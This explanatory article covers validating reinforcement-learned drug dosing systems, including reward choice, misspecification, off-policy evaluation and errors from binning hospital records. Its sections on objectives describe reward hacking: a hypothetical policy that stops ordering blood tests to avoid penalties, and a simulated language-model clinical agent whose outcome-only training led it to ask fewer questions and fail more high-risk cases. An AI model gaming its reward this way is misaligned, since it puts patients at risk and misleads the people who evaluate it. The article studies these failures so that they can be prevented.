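# Validating the safety of reinforcement-learned drug dosing and treatment systems

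## What a learned dosing system is and what has to be validated

A reinforcement-learned dosing system is clinical software that recommends or sets a treatment, most often a drug dose, using a rule that an algorithm learned from data and developers did not write. The developers choose a numerical measure of how well a patient is doing, and the algorithm searches for the treatments that maximize its total over the patient's whole course. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning suited to sequential decisions, where each dose changes the patient's condition before the next one is chosen. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives HIV therapy, epilepsy drugs and the management of sepsis as examples of its use. Validating such a system means finding out whether patients would be safe under its rule, and much of that work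 has to be done before the system treats anyone.

### One decision about insulin

A nurse in an intensive care unit measures the blood glucose of a patient on an insulin drip. The reading is 210 mg/dL and the pump is running at 3 units per hour. Someone must decide whether to keep the rate, change it or stop the insulin. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which is associated with more infections, kidney injury and deaths after heart surgery. Too much can push it below 70 mg/dL, and severely low glucose can injure the brain.

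*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) turned this decision into a dataset, using the hospital records of 12,209 intensive-care patients. It contains 376,310 decisions, one at nearly every glucose measurement, because a clinician would be most likely to ask software for advice then. The terms of reinforcement learning apply to it as follows.

The *state* is the patient data the software has when it makes a decision. Here it can include 140 kinds of entry, such as age, weight, laboratory results and other drugs, from the previous seven days. It describes the patient's real condition only partially. The *action* is the choice to keep the rate, stop the infusion, or change the rate by one of fourteen amounts between minus 5 and plus 5 units per hour.

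The *reward* is the number that the system is trained to maximise. Frost and Harris compute it from the next glucose reading, with a formula that peaks near 112 mg/dL, is positive between about 77 and 165 mg/dL, and is negative outside that range. The formula therefore includes a clinical judgement about which glucose levels are desirable. For example, a reading of 175 mg/dL gets a negative reward, although it lies within the 140–180 mg/dL target that Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) cite for critically ill patients in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*.

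A rate that fixes the glucose within the hour may cause a dangerous low later in the night, so the algorithm maximises the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over the patient's course:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Frost and Harris set it at 0.999 per minute in one version of their experiments, so a reward an hour away keeps 94 per cent of its weight and a reward a day away keeps 24 per cent.

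A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, and a validator has to judge the learned policy. The records come from a different one, the *behaviour policy*, which here means the past decisions of all the clinicians who adjusted those pumps. Nobody wrote it down, so analysts have to infer it from what the clinicians did. The two policies can differ considerably. Desman and colleagues trained a system named GLUCOSE to set hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. In the tenth of test cases where it disagreed most with the clinicians, they had given 5.9 units on average and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8, at a mean glucose of 142 mg/dL. Analysts cannot tell directly from the records how those patients would have fared on GLUCOSE's doses, because the patients did not receive them.

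### How a learned policy differs from other clinical software

Hospitals have long used rules and machines to set doses, and the established ways of checking those do not carry over neatly.

The sliding scale, a common fixed protocol for insulin, is a table that gives a dose for each range of glucose levels. Desman and colleagues criticise it for giving the same dose to very different patients. But a pharmacist can read the whole table in a minute and object to a line in it, which isn't possible with a neural network policy that takes 140 kinds of input.

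A pharmacological dosing model starts from equations for how the body absorbs, distributes and clears a drug. The prescriber picks a target concentration, the equations yield a dose, and a blood test can later show whether the prediction was right. A learned policy need not contain any such equations. *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (Komorowski, 2019), the doctoral thesis behind the field's best-known system, states that its software has "no explicit knowledge of physiological mechanisms and pharmacology".

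Feedback controllers work like thermostats. An engineer sets a target, such as a blood pressure, and the controller raises or lowers the drug dose according to how far the reading is from the target. The engineer can analyse in advance how the controller will respond to a sudden drop. Reinforcement learning can also supply the controller's dosing rule. The systematic review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes one such method for automatic insulin infusion, which its developers tested on simulated patients who ate without alerting the system. Learning the rule from data or simulation, instead of designing it by hand, changes how much an engineer can prove about it beforehand.

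Most hospital staff know clinical AI through risk-prediction alarms such as Sepsis Watch and TREWS, two American systems that flag patients who may be developing sepsis. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers could test these alarms rigorously against what happened to the patients. A treatment recommendation cannot be checked this way, because experts disagree about the right dose and a patient's record shows only the outcome of the treatment given. Gottesman and colleagues also stress that a treatment decision alters both the patient's later health and the options that remain, so its effect is harder to isolate than the accuracy of a single prediction.

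### Why the learning happens offline

Textbook reinforcement learning works by trial and error. A program learning a video game, for example, plays badly for a very long time and improves by learning from its mistakes. Komorowski explains that this cannot work at the bedside because no one may try partly random doses on patients, learning from one real trial at a time would take too long, and no medical simulator is accurate enough to replace a human body.

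Most clinical work therefore uses *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the algorithm learns from stored records and never tries an action on a patient. There are exceptions where a mistake does little harm. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes phone-based programmes that randomise their prompts to exercise or take medication and learn from the response.

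A policy learned offline must also be tested on the same kind of records it was learned from. The method is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how patients would fare under a new policy from records made under another. According to Frost and Harris, this has become the de facto standard for assessing safety and efficacy because prospective trials are so scarce.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known clinical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed to advise on treating sepsis in intensive care (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Sepsis is a severe infection in which the body's own response damages its organs, and it is the main cause of death in hospitals. Blood vessels widen and leak, leaving too little fluid to fill them, and blood pressure falls. Doctors give intravenous fluid to restore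 the lost volume and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the vessels, to raise blood pressure.

How much of each to give has long been unsettled. Guidelines called for 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, yet several studies that Komorowski reviews link excess fluid to kidney injury, heart and lung failure, and death. About half of the rapid infusions that doctors give fail to increase the heart's output. Practice varies widely as a result. Learning from records is conceivable only because of this variation, which provides different treatments to compare.

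The developers cut each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They described the patient at each step with 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and treatments already received. A clustering algorithm grouped similar snapshots into 750 clusters, each of which became a state. To define the actions, the developers divided each treatment into five dose levels, one for zero and four for the quarters of the non-zero doses, which gives 25 combinations.

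| Level | Intravenous fluid (mL in 4 hours) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | up to 50 | up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | more than 530 | more than 0.45 |

The only reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient survived or −100 if the patient died, with survival at 90 days as the main outcome. Komorowski considered adding smaller rewards along the way, such as for reaching a normal blood pressure, but decided against them because the right targets for an individual patient are unknown. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so an outcome 72 hours away kept about 83 per cent of its weight.

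One patient in the thesis illustrates the data the algorithm learned from. Over five steps, the clinicians gave a little fluid, then a little fluid with a moderate vasopressor dose, then somewhat more fluid and no vasopressor for two steps, then neither. The patient died. The algorithm received the five decisions and a single reward of −100, with no indication of which decisions, if any, affected the outcome.

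It gets round this by pooling patients. From the training records the developers counted how often each dose combination, given in each state, led to each other state. These frequencies form a table of probabilities, T. The value of giving action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every state s′ that might follow, R is the reward on arriving there, and V is the expected return from there onwards. The algorithm starts with a random policy, computes these values, switches every state to its highest-valued action and repeats until nothing changes. The table has 752 states (the 750 plus death and discharge) and 25 actions, which makes 18,800 state-action pairs to fill. The training data had no cases for 13,626 of them. The developers also excluded pairs with five cases or fewer, which left an average of about five actions per state.

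The data came from two American databases. MIMIC-III, from a teaching hospital in Boston, supplied 17,083 admissions with sepsis. The developers used four-fifths of these for training and the rest to choose among 500 candidate models. They then tested the chosen model on 79,073 admissions from 128 intensive care units in the second database, the eICU Research Institute's (eRI). For this test they used death in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was not available. The policy recommended less fluid and more frequent vasopressors than the clinicians gave.

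Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2018 that the value of the system's treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of the clinicians' treatments, an estimate that critics disputed within months. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy, and concluded that the system could improve outcomes, without claiming to have shown that it does. In a 2019 reply to the critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device, and stressed that they had evaluated it only on past records.

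An example in the thesis supports that caution. In one of the 750 states, patients have a comfortable mean blood pressure of about 100 mmHg but have already accumulated about 20 litres of surplus fluid. The policy recommends the highest level of fluid and the second-highest level of vasopressor for them, a combination that 2.4 per cent of such patients had received. Komorowski traced this recommendation largely to one patient who survived. Data collection had stopped while that patient was still on heavy treatment, and the algorithm, working as designed, credited the last recorded dose with the full +100 reward.

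### Three degrees of authority

How much harm such a recommendation can do depends on what a clinician must do before it takes effect. Under *advice*, the software displays a dose or a range, and the clinician decides independently and writes the order. Komorowski planned the AI Clinician this way, with the doctor free to follow or ignore it. Under *confirmation*, the software prepares a specific dose, and a clinician must approve it before it takes effect. In a *closed loop*, the software changes the dose itself, without a clinician approving each change.

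Suppose sugar from a drip contaminates a blood sample, and the glucose reads 400 mg/dL when the true value is 110. A nurse advised to triple the insulin has a reason to pause and repeat the test, but a nurse with six other tasks waiting may approve an order that is already filled in. A closed-loop system delivers the insulin unless its designers foresaw false readings. Each increase in the system's authority removes a chance for somebody to notice a mistake, so the evidence has to cover errors that a person would otherwise have caught. According to Zhao, the evidence required should rise with the action's "immediacy and irreversibility". Reversibility also differs between drugs. A doctor can turn down a vasopressor within minutes, but removing surplus fluid may take diuretics or dialysis.

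A system that only advises clinicians also has to be tested. When Sivaraman and colleagues showed AI Clinician recommendations to 24 intensive-care clinicians, some ignored them throughout and some accepted at least part of every one. Others negotiated, following one element of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another. The patient then receives a mixture that neither the software nor the clinician would have produced alone, and evaluating the policy by itself does not cover that mixture.

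Zhao arranges the evidence as a ladder, in which the higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. Applied to dosing, and joined with the questions that Gottesman and colleagues would put to any study, it gives a validator this order of work:

1. Does the reward stand for what matters to patients, and which doses must the system never give?
2. Do the records show what the clinicians knew, what they gave and when they gave it?
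3. Did enough similar patients receive the recommended treatment to estimate its effect?
4. Could an apparent benefit have another cause, such as sicker patients having received different treatment?
5. In which situations would the policy harm a patient?
6. Do clinicians catch an unsafe recommendation?
7. How do patients fare when the system runs in real care?
8. After launch, who will notice that it has stopped being safe, and who can switch it off?

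## Choosing the objective, and the harm a wrong one can do

A policy can maximise its reward and still treat patients badly, because the reward is a number that somebody chose to stand for good care. Engineers call this number a *proxy*, and they call a mismatch between the proxy and the real aim *reward misspecification*. A policy that scores well by exploiting the mismatch is *reward hacking*. This can happen without any intent, because the algorithm keeps whatever behaviour raises the total reward.

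Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted these errors into three kinds, all of which can occur in dosing. In misweighting, the reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions, for example by penalizing dangerously low glucose too lightly. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity in place of the one that matters, such as the cost of care instead of the patient's health. In an error of scope, the reward measures the right quantity over too narrow a domain, for example by counting only deaths in hospital when some patients die in the week after discharge.

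### What each candidate leaves out

The AI Clinician's reward was based only on survival, the hardest outcome to dispute. But a patient who walks home and a patient who leaves on dialysis both earn +100, so the reward does not favor the gentler of two treatments that save equally many lives. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, add that a reward of this form cannot capture secondary aims such as a shorter stay. If it counts only deaths in hospital, a policy can score higher by sending dying patients home. Discounting also makes a longer course score better than a short one for a patient who will die anyway, which probably nobody wanted. At a discount factor of 0.99 per four-hour step, delaying death by 72 hours reduces the penalty from 100 points to 83.

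*Organ-failure scores* give the algorithm feedback at every step. The usual one in sepsis is SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which sums grades from 0 to 4 for six organ systems. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prefers a SOFA-based reward to a purely terminal one because clinicians can interpret it and it covers several organs. The grades are coarse, though. A platelet count can fall from 99 to 51 without changing the score, but a further fall to 49 adds a point. *TECM* (2025) replaces the grades with smooth curves for this reason.

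Smoothing leaves a worse problem in place. In the original scoring, any dose of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, earns at least 3 points, while a mean blood pressure below 70 mmHg without drugs earns 1. A policy could therefore improve the score by stopping the drug and letting the pressure fall. Developers who add a separate penalty for vasopressor use, as the benchmark does, push in the same direction. (SOFA also carries over how sick the patient was to begin with, which can make the treatments of the sickest look harmful.)

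*A single vital sign* is even easier to improve without helping the patient. Vasopressors can raise blood pressure whether or not enough blood reaches the organs, and litres of fluid can raise it while also causing fluid to build up in the lungs. A policy that also decides which tests to order could avoid penalties by not testing. Riachi and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that stops suggesting blood tests because a test might reveal a worsening infection and bring a negative reward.

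*Length of stay* can reward premature discharge, as Zhao notes. It can also reward death, since a patient who dies on the first day has a very short stay. Developers therefore have to decide what length to assign to patients who die. *Cost* leaves out whatever the payer does not pay for. A policy can save money by giving less insulin, and if the damage to eyes and kidneys appears years after the record ends, the reward does not include it.

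*Weighted composites* are meant to cure these omissions by adding several terms together. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment with language models, publishes its coefficients, so a reader can work out what they trade. Survival earns 15 points and death costs 15. Each one-point rise in SOFA costs 0.125. A change in lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, adds

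−2 × tanh(new lactate − old lactate),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A guideline violation costs 10.

A rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate lowers the reward by 1.52 points, as much as a rise of 12 points in SOFA, which is half the entire scale. The violation penalty is a third of the 30-point difference between survival and death, so breaking a guideline increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of survival by more than 33 percentage points. The formula cuts off totals below −20, so a death with a violation scores −20 instead of −25, which reduces the violation penalty for patients who die.

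The lactate term can also give a policy a net reward when a patient's lactate rises and then returns to its starting level. Suppose lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The policy loses 2.0 points for the jump and gains 6.1 for the four falls, a net gain of 4.1, which is more than a quarter of the reward for survival. This loophole exists because the designers capped the effect of large changes to keep interim rewards from swamping the final outcome. It is doubtful that a policy could ever steer a patient's lactate this way, but a validator can find such loops with simple arithmetic before any training begins.

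### Rewards learned from preferences

Developers can also avoid writing a formula and have an algorithm infer the reward from comparisons between patients' courses. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, took the comparisons from hospital discharge summaries. A large language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 (death after rapid or potentially modifiable deterioration) to 5 (survival with good recovery). The developers then paired higher-scored with lower-scored patients and trained a neural network to assign a reward to every combination of state and treatment, so that the better course of each pair would have the larger total. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two courses, the network's probability that the first is better is

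exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give 73 per cent. Pairs with a wide gap in scores counted for more, as did summaries that dealt mainly with sepsis.

Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (0.91 against 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the records of 25,370 intensive-care stays, the learned reward correlated more strongly with days free of organ support than a survival-only reward did (0.48 against 0.38), and slightly less strongly with death. Patients whose treatment was closer to what the resulting policy would have recommended spent more days off organ support and received smaller doses. Tan and colleagues present these results as associations. They adjusted for how ill patients were at baseline, but a patient who deteriorates later also gets more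 drugs and does worse, whatever the policy recommends.

The preferences themselves also need inspection. On the five-point scale, a death after a prolonged and largely irreversible illness scores 2, one point above a rapid death. That ranking may be a fair judgment of past care, since the rapid death may have been preventable, but it also rewards a policy for turning a quick death into a slow one. The scale ranks all survivors, even those with severe unresolved complications, above everyone who died, and some patients would dispute that. The summaries record what clinicians, rather than patients, thought of the course of illness.

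### Blood pressure now or survival at 90 days

Jeter and colleagues, who criticised the AI Clinician soon after it appeared, argued that its reward should penalise low blood pressure during treatment, and cited the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg. Their argument is strong because hours of low pressure can injure organs, and a reward given only at the end does not identify which hours did the damage.

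Komorowski and colleagues agreed in their 2019 reply that avoiding low blood pressure matters, but defended leaving it out of the reward because the right target for each patient is unknown. They also cited trials on blood pressure, urine output and oxygenation as evidence that improving short-term measures can worsen long-term survival. In their experience, doctors already make this mistake by giving excessive fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output, when this may damage organs later. They chose 90-day survival because it "is what matters to patients".

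The general warning is sound, but the reply shows less about blood pressure than it seems to. According to the same passage, randomised trials found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. That is a good reason not to treat 65 mmHg as a critical threshold, but it does not show that raising a low pressure causes deaths. Nor can a comparison between two targets show that leaving a patient at 50 mmHg is harmless.

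Part of the disagreement has a technical answer. Riachi and colleagues describe *potential-based shaping*, a way to give feedback at every step without changing which policy is best. The designer picks any measure Φ of how well the patient is doing, such as the predicted chance of survival, and adds to each step's reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the step, s′ the state after it and γ the discount factor. Over a whole course the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero at death and discharge, all that remains is −Φ of the first state, which no treatment can alter. The algorithm learns faster if Φ is well chosen, and a poor Φ does not change the objective. By the same token, shaping cannot satisfy a critic who thinks that hours of low pressure are a harm in themselves. That harm would have to enter the reward openly, with a weight.

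Many interim rewards do not follow the formula, so adding them can change the policy. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) first trained a policy with +1 for discharge and −1 for death. Using the same patients and algorithm, they then added a reward for falls in the patient's predicted risk of death over each four-hour period, but left out the correction that the formula requires at the final step. The average fluid recommendation dropped from 485 to 419 mL per four hours. The system recommended higher vasopressor doses slightly more often in sepsis without shock, but recommended the drugs less overall. The share of clinicians' decisions that it rejected as inferior fell from 69.9 to 64.0 per cent, but the comparison does not show which policy is safer.

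### A glucose reward, worked through

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, publish a reward that is simple enough to check by hand. They built it for a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy sets the insulin rate and earns a reward for every ten-minute step. For a glucose of x mg/dL, the formula first computes a risk,

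g(x) = 15.09 × [(ln x)^1.084 − 5.381]²,

and then the reward,

R(x) = max[5.1 − g(x), 10 × (5.1 − g(x))].

The second line multiplies good values by ten and leaves bad values unchanged. At 100 mg/dL, ln x is 4.605, and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 5.236. Subtracting 5.381 leaves −0.145. Squaring that and multiplying by 15.09 gives a risk of 0.32. The reward is 10 × 4.78, or +47.8. At 40 mg/dL, which is severe hypoglycaemia, the same steps give a risk of 24.1 and a reward of −19.0.

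| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk g | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.3 | −61.2 |
| 40 | 24.1 | −19.0 |
| 70 | 5.1 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.3 | +47.8 |
| 160 | 2.9 | +22.3 |
| 180 | 5.1 | about 0 |
| 300 | 22.5 | −17.4 |

One step at 100 therefore offsets two steps at 40, with almost 10 points left over. The scores for 40 and 300 in the table are also nearly the same, although twenty minutes at 40 is an emergency and twenty minutes at 300 usually is not.

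Two invented one-hour treatment plans show how this could affect a choice, if we ignore discounting and the readings in between. The aggressive plan gives four steps at 100 and two at 40. The cautious plan gives six steps at 160.

| Version of the reward | Aggressive plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| As published | +153 | +134 |
| Good values not multiplied by ten | −19 | +13 |
| Penalty below 70 mg/dL doubled | +115 | +134 |

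The published version ranks the hour with twenty minutes of severe hypoglycaemia first. Either change reverses the order, and multiplying the penalty for low readings by slightly more than 1.5 would be enough.

Frost and colleagues do add a separate penalty of −10,000, and end the simulation, if glucose drops below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL. That penalty equals the reward for about 209 good steps, or 35 hours of good control. It should keep a policy well away from those extremes, but it doesn't apply at 40 mg/dL. None of this undermines the study, which compared ways of preparing the timing of data. The arithmetic also shows only what the formula permits, and the trained policies may have behaved differently. Copying the reward into a system meant for patients would be dangerous.

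### When a changed reward changed the behaviour

Pan and colleagues used an earlier version of the same kind of simulator to train policies that minimise the medical risk from abnormal glucose. They then judged the policies by the expected cost to the patient, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Larger neural networks lowered the risk of hypoglycaemia more than smaller ones, but they gave more insulin, which raised the total cost. Pan and colleagues count that as a failure for a patient who struggles to pay for insulin.

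Later studies swapped the proxy and the true aim. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the cost of insulin is the faulty proxy and health risk is the true aim. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports the expected result, a policy that minimises spending but not the risk to the patient's health. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps these roles. The literature therefore labels the same two conflicting objectives in opposite ways, and no simulator can settle which labelling is right, because that depends on whose interests the system serves.

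A proxy reward can correlate with the true aim and still produce a policy that does worse on that aim. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards across traffic, epidemic, game and glucose simulations, and five of them led to worse results on the true aim. In most cases the proxy and the aim were positively correlated, even in the policies that went wrong. Showing that SOFA tracks survival in past records therefore does not show that a policy trained on SOFA will improve survival, because training favours the cases where the two diverge.

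A heavier weight on a good aim can also backfire. Lee and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, modelled 200 patients over 30 days, with a policy that chose among three hypothetical antibiotics each day. The reward gave points for reducing bacteria and subtracted points for cost, for failure to cure and for resistance. The resistance penalty was

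η × (ρ + 20ρ̄²),

where ρ is the resistant share of the patient's own bacteria, ρ̄ is the ward average and η sets the strength. Lee and Liu trained one policy each at η = 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. The policy with the heaviest penalty on resistance ended with the most resistance of the three, and the fewest cures.

That policy had nearly stopped prescribing the strongest drug. Lee and Liu's tentative interpretation is that severe infections then cleared slowly, which left patients infectious for longer. Only one policy was trained per setting, so an unlucky training run could also explain the result. All three policies still did better than the simple prescribing rules in the comparison.

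The weights in the same simulation reveal little on their own, because the terms they multiply differ greatly in size. For the most common type of prescriber, treatment has a weight of 1.9 and resistance 1.8. In the main experiment, where η was 0.4, the resistance penalty is 2.2 points before weighting when half of a patient's bacteria and half of the ward's are resistant. A term in the treatment score gives a penalty of 80 points for prescribing the strongest drug to a mildly ill patient. Lee and Liu warn against reading the weights as a ranking and acknowledge that this term favours the sensible-looking pattern the policy learned.

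In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) observed behavior close to the evasion that Riachi and colleagues had imagined. They trained a language model on simulated cases in which it could request findings before committing to an action. Under an outcome-only reward, the model received the value of its final action minus 0.03 points for each finding it requested. In urgent diagnosis, this training raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285 but lowered the score on high-risk cases from 0.160 to 0.098. The model's requests fell from 2.5 to 1.8 per case, although the best possible strategy would involve almost four requests.

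Only two of the 60 diagnostic test cases were high-risk, so that fall is at most an illustration. A second task, in which the model reviewed requests for repeat prescriptions, had seven high-risk cases. For this task, the model first learned a careful procedure from worked examples. Outcome-only training then raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered its high-risk score from 0.195 to 0.032, and the model again asked fewer questions.

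Murphy and Saenz also tried a dense reward, which gave extra credit during training for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In diagnosis, it raised the average score to 0.313 and brought the high-risk score back to 0.157. In a third task, adjusting the dose of an anticoagulant, the effect depended on the size of the credit. The model asked 1.2 questions per case with a small credit, 2.7 with a medium one and 4.1 with a large one, against an ideal of 3.0. Yet the medium credit had a lower average score (−0.036) than the small credit (−0.010) or no credit (−0.012), both of which produced models that usually asked a single question. A developer choosing by average score would have picked the small credit, even though its model asked too few questions.

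All of these patients were simulated. None of the studies described here documents an injury to a real patient from a reinforcement-learned policy with a badly chosen reward. This is weak reassurance, because so few learned policies have been used to treat anyone. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Of these, 45 relied solely on past records, two used simulators and three tested their systems prospectively in people. The nearest evidence from real patients comes from trials that Komorowski and colleagues cite, in which human clinicians pursued short-term numerical targets.

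### Setting the weights and testing them

Choosing the weights in a reward is a decision about patients, and a programmer should not make it alone. Zhao asks developers to document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules are inviolable. A workable group would include the clinicians who will use the system, a pharmacist and people who have been through the treatment. Developers can ask them to compare concrete courses of treatment rather than propose coefficients, since hardly anyone has an opinion on whether lactate should have a weight of 2. For example, if the group sees the two invented hours of glucose control and prefers the cautious one, the penalty for low readings in that reward must grow by more than half. A few dozen such pairs, chosen where the stakes differ, will determine most weights and show where the group disagrees. The developers should keep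 the answers so that a later reviewer can trace each weight to a judgement.

Some outcomes should not have a price. Zhao advises against representing a hard clinical exclusion only as a large negative reward, because the algorithm can then trade it away. The remedy is to keep such limits outside the reward. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), for example, rewards improvement in SOFA and sets a separate limit of 8.5 mmol/L on lactate. The wording of a limit matters here. Many methods restrict only the average amount of violation, which, as Zhao points out, may not be enough when one rare violation is severe. A rule on the action itself, such as no increase in insulin while glucose is below 70 mg/dL, applies to every patient every time. (Added penalties for particular unsafe decisions in sepsis can help as well, but they remain prices.)

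The developers then test how sensitive the policy is to the reward weights, which Zhao would make a primary analysis. They halve and double each weight in turn, retrain the policy several times at each setting with different random starts, and compare the doses recommended for the same patients. Repeating the training shows whether a difference comes from the weight or from chance, which Lee and Liu could not tell from single runs. Predicted returns can't be used for this comparison because each reward has its own units. Tan and colleagues had the same problem and judged all their policies on a common set of outcomes, including death, days free of organ support and the average amount of fluid and vasopressor given per time step. Results for rare high-risk patients need to be reported separately, since the averages in Murphy and Saenz's experiments moved in the opposite direction from the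 results for those patients.

Clinicians should also read individual treatment courses. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated courses under a sepsis policy with what had happened in hospital. It found that the model predicted patients would go home without first coming off vasopressors, which a table of average returns would not have revealed.

If a modest change in a weight reverses the recommended treatment for some group of patients, the specification is incomplete, and choosing the version with the best score does not fix that. The people who set the weights have to review those patients' cases and decide what they want treatment to achieve. Until they have, the system should make no recommendation for that group.

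## Turning hospital records into decisions without distorting time

A learning algorithm credits each outcome to the treatments that come before it in the records. The usual way of preparing records often changes the order of events, which can lead a system to learn harmful doses even if its reward is well chosen.

Hospital data arrive irregularly. A nurse may check a patient's glucose three times in an hour and then not again until the next shift, and some blood tests come back once a day. Standard reinforcement learning assumes decisions at regular intervals, so developers cut each patient's record into windows of equal length, a step called *binning*. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used binned data. Four hours was the most common window length, and 16 studies used only that length. Only one of the 50 explicitly modelled the irregular timing of decisions.

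### One morning, paired three ways

To bin a record, a developer picks a starting time and a window length, then splits the record into windows. Software reduces each window to a few numbers. It usually averages the measurements, and carries the last value forward if a window has none. For treatments, it may add up the fluid, take the highest vasopressor dose or average the insulin rate over time. It then joins the windows into rows, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. The developer has to decide which window's treatments to pair with which window's measurements.

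The same morning in a patient's record can give three different rows of training data. In an invented example, a patient is on 2 units of insulin per hour, and the record is divided into four-hour windows that start at 04:00, 08:00 and 12:00. Glucose is 150 mg/dL at 05:00, 140 at 07:00 and 08:30, and 260 at 10:40. At 10:54 the nurse raises the insulin to 5 units per hour, and by 11:50 glucose is down to 170. The afternoon readings are 145 and 135.

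| Pairing | State (glucose, mg/dL) | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment with the same window's measurements | 190 | 2.8 units per hour | 140 |
| Treatment with the previous window's measurements | 145 | 2.8 units per hour | 190 |
| Actual decision | 260 | raise from 2 to 5 units per hour | 170, after 70 minutes |

The pump never ran at 2.8 units per hour. That figure is the average of 174 minutes at 2 and 66 minutes at 5.

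The first row contains *look-ahead bias*: the state includes information from after the decision. Its 190 is the mean of 140, 260 and 170, but the nurse had not seen the 170, which the extra insulin helped to produce. The faster the insulin works, the milder the original problem looks. In sepsis, a vasopressor that quickly restores a patient's blood pressure can make the pressure look nearly normal at the time the doctor gave the drug. The software also has to advise at the bedside at 10:54, before the 11:50 reading exists.

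Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such misalignment on sepsis treatment in *Off by a beat*. Frost and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that pairing treatments with measurements from the same window carries a significant risk of look-ahead bias. The recommended correction is to shift the data by one step, pairing each window's treatment with the measurements from the window before, so that the state contains nothing from after the treatment began.

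In the second row of the table, the shift has changed this patient's state to 145, a normal glucose value from before 08:00. The 260 that prompted the nurse to give extra insulin is now in the next state, where it looks like a result of that insulin. An algorithm trained on this row learns that giving more insulin at a normal glucose makes glucose rise. This is a *causal inversion*, because the trigger and the response have changed places.

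Inversions at low glucose are more dangerous. Suppose the 10:40 reading had been 55 and the nurse had stopped the pump. After the shift, the row would show normal glucose, then insulin being stopped, then glucose falling. Enough such rows could train the algorithm to keep insulin running in patients who are heading for hypoglycaemia.

### How often the order reverses

Inversions are common when clinicians respond quickly. If a boundary is equally likely to fall anywhere, two events L minutes apart land in the same window of W minutes with probability

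1 − L/W,

provided that L is smaller than W. For the 14 minutes between the invented patient's spike and the nurse's response, this gives 77 per cent with one-hour windows and 94 per cent with four-hour windows.

Frost and colleagues measured the effect in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for high readings (above 180 mg/dL) followed by an increase in insulin, and low readings (below 70 mg/dL) followed by a decrease or a stop, allowing up to four hours for the response. They found 39,342 high pairs with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 low pairs with a median delay of 8 minutes. When they binned the records with the one-step shift, more than 70 per cent of the pairs were inverted even with one-hour windows, and the share grew as the windows widened.

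That figure is for insulin, which nurses adjust within minutes of a reading. A doctor who changes a diuretic on the morning round may be responding to last night's blood test, and the previous window could be the right one for that decision. The shift suits treatments whose triggers usually fall in an earlier window, so a validator has to check the delay between trigger and treatment for each drug.

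Averaging the readings within a window also distorts the record, however the windows are paired. Readings of 50 and 150 mg/dL average to a healthy 100, which hides the hypoglycaemia. Frost and colleagues found that binning hid many high and low readings in this way and often merged several insulin adjustments into one.

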